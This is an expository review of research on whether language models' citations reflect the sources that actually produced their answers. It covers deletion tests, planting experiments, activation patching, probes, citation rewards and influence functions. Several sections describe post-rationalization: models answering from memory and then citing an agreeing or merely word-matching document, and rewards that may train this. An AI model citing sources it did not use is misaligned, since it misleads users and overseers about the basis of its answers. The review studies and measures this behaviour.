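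The score is also harder to interpret because it applies to an exact piece of text. In the test on Llama, the fixed answer said that the coating turns blue when heated above 400 degrees, although the question asked only about the colour. Deleting the news item makes both details less probable, so the score combines the two effects. Scoring only the word "blue" would be closer to what the user asked. Even then, the word may become less probable only because the model would have used a synonym.

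Finally, a passage may affect the answer through its wording or position rather than what it states. The nightlife article that repeats "Berlin" is one example, and a passage may also have more influence just because it comes last. Further experiments can separate these explanations. If the answer stays as probable when the passage is paraphrased, the exact wording was not essential. If moving the passage changes its score, position matters. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, and replacing it with an unrelated passage of the same length controls for this. If the model has no firm memory of the fact, an experimenter can also change the passage's claim while keeping nearly all its words, as in the earlier Bonn example.

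## Testing whether the cited document produced the answer

Deletion tests show which sources an answer depends on, but not whether the model cites those sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, combine the two questions in a definition of a faithful citation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents before it answers.) A citation of a document for a statement is faithful if it meets three conditions:

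1. The document was among those retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document helped to cause the statement.

Support tests check only the second condition. A model can pass them by answering from memory and then citing a document that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their version of the Berlin example, a model that can name Germany's capital from memory might cite the page that names the capital, or the nightlife page because it contains the word "Berlin". Both citations are post-rationalized, but only the one to the nightlife page looks wrong to a reader.

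Models usually write a citation after the statement it belongs to, just as a person may write a sentence from a book and add the footnote afterwards. The citation is still faithful if the document it names helped to produce the statement. But documents that a search program attaches to a finished answer, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT, cannot meet the third condition.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. First, changing the relevant information in the cited document should make the model either change its statement or arrive at it in another way. Second, adding irrelevant material to the prompt should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

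### Planting words from the answer

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer they took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended this phrase to a different document, ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for the phrase.

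| Document that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's summary refers to the middle figure when it reports that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. This figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often Command R+ cites unfaithfully in ordinary use. It also leaves out many trials, because the original phrase reappeared in the second answer in only 63 to 70 per cent of cases. For random documents, the phrase reappeared in 936 of 1,344 trials, and the model cited the altered document in 116 of those 936. If the 57 per cent was calculated in the same way, it comes to between 36 and 40 per cent of all trials of that kind.

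Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They gave the model five numbered passages and told it to end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation. From each sentence with a citation, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to a passage not cited in the answer.

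In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

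The control runs the same prompt without the planted words, which gives

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had the model always pick its most probable token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. They had to measure the control when they replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

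The control mattered most when the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited this passage somewhere in its new answer in 100 per cent of cases, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. The rate with planting was 79 to 90 per cent, which does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization. Planting did raise the rate at which the model cited the passage for the original claim, by 11 to 20 percentage points.

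Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates for the main test.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
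| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3.0 points worse than the base model. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. The rewards make this result unsurprising, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

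The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. An agent might cite differently after a search of its own. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the base model, so the comparison covers only the questions that each model answered.

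### Why the two studies disagree

The rate for relevant but uncited documents was 57 per cent in Wallat and colleagues' study and at most 14.8 per cent for the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only trials in which the old phrase reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all trials. Counting every trial would lower the 57 per cent only to somewhere near 40 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan also found that the four words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nobody had planted them, so their reappearance does not show that planting had any effect.

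The citation format probably explains much of the rest. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan's models could give only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. Adding an unnecessary source is a less serious error than dropping the right one, and the first study's figure may include both.

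The first study altered documents that Command R+ had judged relevant, so some may have supported the statement before any text was planted, while the second altered passages chosen by a simple keyword search. The studies also used different models and lengths of planted text, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Even within the second study, the rate for the same model was about five times as high on HAGRID as on RAGTruth. With this much variation, a single figure for how often a model post-rationalizes would mean very little.

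### Whether a moved citation was unfaithful to begin with

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that if a citation moves, it was never evidence of where the answer came from. Their experiment doesn't show this, because a citation could move whether or not it was originally faithful. Suppose the model took Ledger's name from the article about him, so its first citation meets all three conditions. After planting, the model may still take the name from the article but cite the television episode because of the matching words. In that case, only the second citation is unfaithful. If the model instead produced the name without using either document, neither citation was faithful.

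Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for why the model cites the altered passage. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contains the claim's words, so the model may be citing it to follow the instruction. This is hard to accept for "Heath Ledger plays the", which isn't a complete statement. But four words can state a fact, as in "Kampala is Uganda's capital", and the altered passage would then support the claim. A person could check a sample to see how often this happens, but the researchers have not done so. Wallat and colleagues mention that the test also assumes the planted words don't change how the model reaches its answer.

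A moved citation shows that matching words can be enough for a model to cite a document, which makes citations weaker evidence of use. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the model cites a document if that document produced the statement, divided by the probability that the model cites it if the document did not produce the statement. If the model cites whichever document shares the answer's wording, it will often cite such a document in both cases, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

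Citations can also change for reasons unrelated to matching words. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, took 113 pairs of retrieved documents in which both documents supported the same fact, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite only its final answer, with the rest of the conversation fixed. When they presented one document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, it received on average half a citation more per answer, and the other document lost almost none. The effect on whether the model cited the document at all was too small to establish. When they regenerated answers from identical prompts for a subset of cases, 15 per cent of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed. A planting experiment on a system that picks tokens at random therefore needs repeated runs without planting, or researchers may mistake this variation for post-rationalization.

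A citation that doesn't change when a few words are planted elsewhere may still be unfaithful. A model could answer from memory, then find the passage that best supports its answer and cite it every time. The citation would pass the test even though the passage had not helped to produce the answer.

### Changing the fact in every passage

The other test that Wallat and colleagues derived is better at detecting answers from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original, since the original was no longer in the prompt.

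They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to 13.3 per cent for the one with 14 billion, and was 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 per cent of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

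The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that accepts a date that is off by three years but rejects one that is off by 150 must be reading the passages. Some answers counted as coming from memory might therefore have come from the passage if its date had been plausible. The opposite error is also possible. When the original passage agrees with the model's memory, either may be enough to produce the answer, so a model that follows a false date may still have given the true date from memory.

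Larger models sometimes flagged the change. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the passage's date, the date learned in training and a comment that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent, with no change in its behaviour.

They also checked whether an automatic support test could pick out the answers from memory. They measured this by the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen answer from memory worse than a randomly chosen answer from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. When the test compared each claim from Qwen2.5-7B with its cited passage, the result was 0.53. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is plausible in ordinary use, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because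 the edited passages no longer contained the remembered date, and a careful reader would have rejected every one of these citations. The test missed the changed dates, so a better one should do well on the edited passages and still fail on unedited ones.

Leave-one-out scores did only slightly better, at 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the model. The best methods compared the probability of the disputed date with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. Most of their success came from the probabilities without documents, which show whether the model had already learned the date. A model that has learned a date can still copy it from a page, so even these methods mainly detect what the model had learned rather than whether it used the page to answer.

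### Swapping activations between two runs

All of these experiments change the prompt and observe the output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They used activation patching, which involves running a model on two similar prompts, copying an activation from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes.

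One prompt contained a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", followed by a question about the capital of Uganda. The other asked the same question but contained an irrelevant document with a matching structure, in which the names had about the same number of tokens. The model had instructions to cite the document only if it used it. After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers subtracted the full stop's logit (the model's raw score for the token) from the bracket's, and called the result D. They then calculated

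patching score = (D after patching − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

Suppose, for example, that D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises D to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, so this activation restores half of the difference. Copying in this direction tests whether a component is enough to produce a citation, and copying in the other direction tests whether the citation needs that component.

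Van Dort and Heuss found no single component that controls citation. Corrupting one attention head in the middle layers removed more than 60 per cent of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. This suggests that several conditions must be met at the same time before the model cites.

The name of the subject was particularly important. The word "Uganda" appears in the question in both prompts, but its activation differs because only one prompt mentions Uganda earlier, in the document. Copying this activation between the runs could restore the citation or prevent it. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question. The activation at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, and they suggest that the model may select its citations in parallel with answering.

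The conclusion about names fits the Heath Ledger case, but the experiment could hardly have found anything else. If the two documents have the same structure and differ mainly in their names, names are what distinguishes the relevant one. A stronger test would use a document that mentions Uganda without giving its capital, such as one about its gorillas. If the same components made the model cite that document too, matching names would be enough to produce the citation. The suggestion about parallel processes also needs more evidence, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap.

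They did show that they could control citation through the components they had found. Multiplying the output of one set by 1.2 restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Scaling another set to 0.6 of its normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

They then amplified the same components, without readjustment, on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. A response counted as correctly cited only if it cited all the necessary documents and no others. Amplification raised the share of correctly cited responses from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. Some responses failed only because of their format, as when the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of using brackets. But choosing among several documents is also harder than deciding whether to cite the only one available. Amplification also makes the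 model more likely to cite without making the cited document more likely to have produced the answer, so a restored citation may be just as unfaithful as any other.

### Reading the source from activations

If a model's activations differ between recalling a fact and reading one, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) might detect the difference without any change to the prompt. To train a probe, researchers need examples whose source they know. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) introduces AttriWiki, a dataset in which only one source can supply each answer.

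The experiment used passages from Wikipedia, with up to three names chosen from each. A name counted as known if the model could produce it without seeing the passage, in response to any of three prompts. For a known name, every mention was removed from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. An unknown name stayed in the passage, so that the model had to read it, and a different name was removed so that the two kinds of passage would look alike. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name.

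For instance, a model that knows who painted *The Scream* might get a passage about the painting with every mention of Edvard Munch removed, followed by "The painter is called". If the model had never heard of a village's first mayor, it would get a passage about the village that includes the mayor's name.

The probe combines the activations from the model's layers into a weighted average h, and calculates

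P(answer from memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Brink and colleagues trained probes for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On new examples, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96, averaged over the two classes. The highest scores came from a slightly more complex probe that read the activations at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording was enough to predict some of the answers but far from all of them.

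A probe could score well on AttriWiki by detecting only whether the prompt contains the answer, whether or not the model took it from there. To test this, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe classified 92 per cent of these answers as coming from memory, so the presence of a passage alone did not usually cause errors. But when the unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, the simple probe's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex one's to 0.54, close to chance. The probes evidently respond in part to whether the answer's words appear in the prompt.

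The most informative cases are those where the model has the answer in memory and the passage also states it, which is common in practice. The probe classified 87.1 per cent of these answers as coming from the prompt. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models with both sources tend to use the prompt. They point out, correctly, that a probe detecting only whether the model had the fact in memory would have classified these answers as coming from memory. But a probe detecting whether a relevant passage stated the answer would also have classified them as coming from the prompt. AttriWiki contains no examples with both sources, so there is no independent record of which source the model used.

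Prompts with conflicting sources provide a partial test. Each contains a false statement that contradicts something the model learned in training, so the answer shows which source the model used. The AttriWiki probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on these prompts, higher than an earlier probe designed for such conflicts. It can therefore detect more than the contents of the prompt, though less reliably than the 0.96 score suggests. A model may also work differently when its sources agree than when they conflict.

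A probe of this kind detects whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the prompt as a whole. If the prompt contains five documents, even a perfect probe could not identify which one the model used, so it could not establish whether a citation is faithful. It would be most useful for flagging cited answers that probably came from memory.

### Training models to cite what they used

Since rewarding correct answers does not improve citations, an obvious remedy is to reward the citations themselves. Most such rewards depend on whether the cited text supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, includes a reward component in which a language model scores the cited text's support for each claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also requires the supported claims to form a chain leading to the final answer.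 Both rewards should make answers easier to check. But a model could get either reward by answering from memory and then finding a page that agrees, so these rewards may encourage skilful post-rationalization.

*RSAT* (2026) shows that citations can get much worse while answers remain good. It trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite individual cells, and part of the reward is for faithful citation. A Qwen model trained without that part scored 0.117 for faithfulness, compared with 0.977 when it was included. Its answers were about as accurate, and it still cited real cells in the correct format, but its choice of cells was essentially random.

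Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, base the reward on deletion. Let R be a statement, C all the documents and E the sentences that the model cites for R. If the citation is necessary, deleting E should make R less probable. If it is sufficient, keeping only E should leave R about as probable as before. The reward adds the two measures:

[log P(R | C) − log P(R | C without E)] + [log P(R | E) − log P(R | C)] = log P(R | E) − log P(R | C without E)

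For each statement, the model generates ten possible citations, and the method keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also used the chosen citations to train the model to cite better on its first attempt. Average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 when the method also chose among ten citations from the trained model. These scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the reported gain is in support. The experiments do not show how many more of the citations named text that had influenced the statement, although the reward was based on that influence.

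The reward also has the same problem with redundant sources as deletion does. In the earlier example, where either document A or document B alone can raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.95, citing only A earns 0 because B remains when A is deleted, while citing both earns about 1.56. The model therefore learns to cite both, which seems reasonable with two documents but less so with ten copies of a press release. If the model has memorized the statement, every citation earns about 0, so the reward encourages neither choosing a supporting document nor omitting the citation.

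Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning their planting test into a training penalty that applies whenever a citation follows the planted words. The penalty would take little compute, but nobody has yet reported training a model with it. A model might learn only to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage, and the penalty would not apply when the model answers from memory and cites a page that does support the answer.

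Zhou and colleagues trained models on the results of removal tests. The model answered a question and ended with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on. The researchers then removed the information and asked the question four more times. If the model had originally given the answer that the information pointed to, but gave it at most once in the four reruns, the correct line named that information. If it still gave that answer at least three times, the correct line was "none". They trained the model on its own responses with the last line corrected.

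Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of how often the model names a source that affected its answer and how often it leaves out one that did not. Guessing gives 0.50. When the sources were users' suggestions, training raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. None of the eleven leading commercial models they tested without this training scored above 0.66 on a larger set of such questions. The test closest to document citation used passages from another dataset that argued for wrong answers to science questions. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on this test from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, mainly because the model stopped naming passages that had not affected its answer.

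The gains were smaller when a prompt contained two sources that disagreed, and models trained only on single sources scored 0.75 to 0.79. In most of the remaining errors, the model failed to name a source that mattered. The questions had short answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a long report based on dozens of documents.

A model trained this way would write "none" after naming Berlin as the capital of Germany, even with the encyclopedia entry in its prompt, because it would have given the same answer without the entry. Wallat and colleagues think this is the right behaviour and that a faithful model answering from memory should say so or leave out the citation. A reader still needs the entry to check the answer, so a system could list the documents that support an answer separately from those that changed it.

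## Tracing an answer to the training data

When a model answers from memory, its sources are among the texts it was trained on, so they can't be tested by deleting a document from the prompt. The ideal test would remove one of those training texts, retrain the model from scratch, and check whether the answer had become less probable. But a training corpus can contain hundreds of millions of texts, and each would need its own training run, so nobody does this for a large model. Researchers instead estimate the effect of retraining, or they retrain small models with many texts removed at once.

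### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions, a method from statistics, to neural networks. The method estimates how a model's output would change if a text were removed from the training data, without retraining the model. It calculates the effect of giving the text very slightly more or less weight in training, then extrapolates to removing it.

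Let θ stand for the weights, L(θ, z) for the model's loss on a text z, and n for the number of training texts. Training looks for the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give one text z a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z)

With ε = 0, this is the original model. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's own share of the average, which leaves the model trained without z. At a minimum, the slope of the total loss is zero in every direction, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Extra weight on z tilts the loss, so the weights move until the curvature of the loss cancels the tilt. The rate at which they move is

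dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes its curvature. Multiplying the rate by −1/n predicts the weights after z's removal. Multiplying again by the gradient for the query z′ (the question together with the model's answer) predicts the effect on the answer:

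rise in the answer's loss without z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

The training gradient, on the right, gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the weights. The pull is stronger for a text that the model still predicts badly, so unusual texts can have a large influence. The query gradient, on the left, shows which changes to the weights would affect the answer. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training texts, which Koh and Liang describe as resisting z's removal. The same pull moves the weights a long way if the change has little effect on the probability of those texts, but hardly at all if it would make many of them less probable, which is where the curvature is high.

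A toy model shows how accurate the estimate is. The model has one weight θ, which is its prediction for every input, and its loss on a training number y is (θ − y)²/2. If the training data are five 10s and five 0s, the best weight is their average, 5. The gradient for a 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing one 10 will change the weight by −5/10, to 4.5. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives 40/9, or about 4.44.

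Koh and Liang made the same comparison with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They retrained it without each of 500 influential images in turn, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They also found that influence differs from resemblance. Some training images of a 7 lowered the classifier's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because the two images were very different as inputs.

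### Approximations for large models

The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the lowest point. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The standard fixes make the formula usable but change what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a score as the trained model's sensitivity to giving a text more weight, rather than a direct prediction about retraining. Retraining is itself a noisy benchmark, because randomness in training can change the effect of removing a single text.

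Size is the other obstacle. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 8 billion rows and as many columns. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this:

- **GradSim** ignores the curvature and treats the Hessian as the identity matrix. A training text scores highly if it would push the weights in the same direction as the query.
- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, and plays down directions in which many queries have large gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed it this way because texts that merely resembled the wording of the question kept reaching the top of the list.
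- **K-FAC** handles each layer of the network separately. It approximates the layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, on the assumption that these are statistically independent.

In their versions of all three, Sindlinger and colleagues compress the gradients and scale them to the same length, so the score measures only how similar two gradients are in direction. Without the scaling, a few texts with very large gradients would dominate every list.

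Tracing an answer to the training data still takes a lot of computation and storage. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to store compressed gradients for 365 million passages. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used a K-FAC variant in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Ranking a whole training corpus for one question with that variant takes about as much computation as training the model, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents.

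### Finding texts that state a fact

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, gave the name "fact tracing" to the search for the training texts that taught a model a fact. They chose facts that the model mT5 could not yet state, trained it further on sentences expressing them, and tested whether various methods could pick those sentences out from others. For comparison they used BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

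Keyword search scored 77.6 on a scale where 100 means that a sentence stating the fact always came first. The best method based on the model scored 67.7. The researchers also tested invented facts about entities with names like "entity-3300", writing each fact in several forms so that matching words would help less. On these, a gradient method did better, scoring 100 to keyword search's 87.7.

One likely reason for the reversal is that mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, the source of the real facts, and may have partly learned some of them before the experiment. When a text states a fact the model has already learned, its gradient is close to zero. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation and treat it as a problem for gradient methods. But if the model learned almost nothing from the text, a low score is arguably correct, and the mistake is to assume that the model must have learned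 a fact from every text that states it.

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages. For 5,415 facts, they checked whether the top-ranked passages entailed the fact. Separately, they gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and recorded how much the fact's probability rose.

| Method of choosing passages | Score for finding a passage that states the fact (maximum 1) | Average rise in the fact's probability |
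|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.69 | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11 points |

In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability by 0.90 points, while sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by 0.52.

These figures somewhat overstate TrackStar's performance, because a single training step changes the answer's probability by roughly the product of the two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes when it chooses passages. The step also comes after training has finished, when a passage from which the model learned a fact early on may have very little effect. The experiment therefore shows that the finished model is often more sensitive to other texts than to those stating the fact, but it doesn't show which texts the model originally learned from.

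Some of the other texts are easy to explain. For the prompt asking which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. For the prompt asking where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), it was a biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on associations, such as those between names and nationalities, when it lacks information about the person. Another passage said that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam, which is good but not conclusive evidence that his native language was Dutch. A few passages were probably noise, such as a podcast about comics for the prompt asking where Cadillac was founded.

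A name is evidence of nationality in the weak sense. People called Alemayehu are more likely than most to be Ethiopian, so a guess based on the name has a likelihood ratio above 1. But the professor's biography doesn't support the claim that another man died in Addis Ababa. The user sees the same confident answer they would see if the model had been trained on an obituary.

Ruis and colleagues found a similar gap in two other models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents stated the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figure was 30 per cent. These figures may be low because the sample contained only part of the training data, the larger model's questions were more obscure, and the researchers chose to include questions that the models got wrong. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages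 were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. The gap may be smaller in today's much larger models, though it remained in the largest model they tested.

### Removing the texts and retraining

A researcher who finds an influential text that doesn't state the fact can't easily tell whether the model really used it or the method made a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by starting with texts whose importance they could check:

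1. They split a corpus into the sentences with a certain property and the rest.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that had the property.
3. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, since the full model had apparently learned these from the removed sentences.
4. They scored training sentences for their influence on those items and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed part.

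The properties were four points of English grammar and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each grammar item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. To pass on a fact, the model had to rank the right answer above all the other candidates (about 32 on average) in each of three wordings.

The researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the right version minus their influence on the wrong version. Sentences that merely mention boys would help "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so they would score near zero. The table gives results for the largest models, which had trained on about 5 billion tokens.

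| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Top ten from the removed part (best influence method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | 30% |
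| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar items and almost zero on the facts. In three of the four grammar tests, removing the sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below, so the models had learned from them. The three influence methods also did much better than choosing at random from about 5 million sentences. K-FAC was best for grammar, TrackStar was best for facts, and GradSim was usually worst.

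Keyword search found the removed sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", where the word itself identifies them. It did badly on facts in this test, mainly because the right and wrong versions differ only in the answer. Subtracting one from the other left a search for "France" as opposed to "Germany", and "Paris" no longer affected the ranking. Results improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the right version alone, so the test does not contradict the earlier finding that keyword search is good at locating stated facts. Outside an experiment, the subtraction is often impossible because it requires already knowing the right answer.

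The results for facts are less straightforward. The model trained on Wikipedia knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that appeared often enough to learn. The filter then removed every sentence in which it found both names, along with many that mentioned only one, but the retrained model lost only 261 of those facts. The filter may have missed some unusual forms of the names, and the model could have guessed other answers from general patterns. Removal even helped with some facts. With "Warsaw" gone, for instance, "Prague" had less competition as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance probably accounts for some of the gains and losses.

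For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, most of the top ten texts still came from elsewhere. Only 19 per cent of the texts K-FAC selected mentioned both names, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight, so some of these fragments are probably artefacts of the method.

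But a sentence from outside the removed part isn't necessarily a mistake. Retraining showed that the removed sentences were jointly necessary, but not that they were sufficient or that the remaining sentences contributed nothing. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, yet it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

### Direct and indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues tested sentences of this kind by removing them. They call a sentence direct evidence for a grammatical rule if it contains the relevant construction, and indirect evidence if it lacks the construction but has properties informative about it. For each of 15 rules, they ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence and used hand-written filters to drop the direct evidence from the ranking. They then retrained a small model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained. As a control,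 they retrained it without 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for every rule and in all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for a different rule typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the sentences were not just useful for learning English in general. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did.

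One rule concerns pronouns in sentences like "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her", where "herself" would be wrong. The indirect evidence included "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." In both sentences, an ordinary pronoun refers to someone other than the subject of its verb. Direct evidence made up only 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for the median rule, and no more than about a third for any rule.

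However, whether evidence counts as direct or indirect depends on the filters. For the rule that "this" takes a singular noun and "those" a plural one, the indirect evidence included a sentence containing "those products". Most people would call that a direct example, but it counted as indirect only because "products" was not on the filter's word list. For that rule, the experiment shows that models generalise from one noun to another, which is less surprising than learning a construction they have never seen.

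Five rules had enough direct examples for 60,000 to be removed, and removing them did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. But many direct examples stayed in the corpus and could have served the same purpose, so this result doesn't make direct evidence less important. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the direct examples they could find, accuracy usually collapsed. The two studies used different models and mostly different rules, but together they suggest that a model often needs both direct and indirect evidence. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the model's knowledge came from each.

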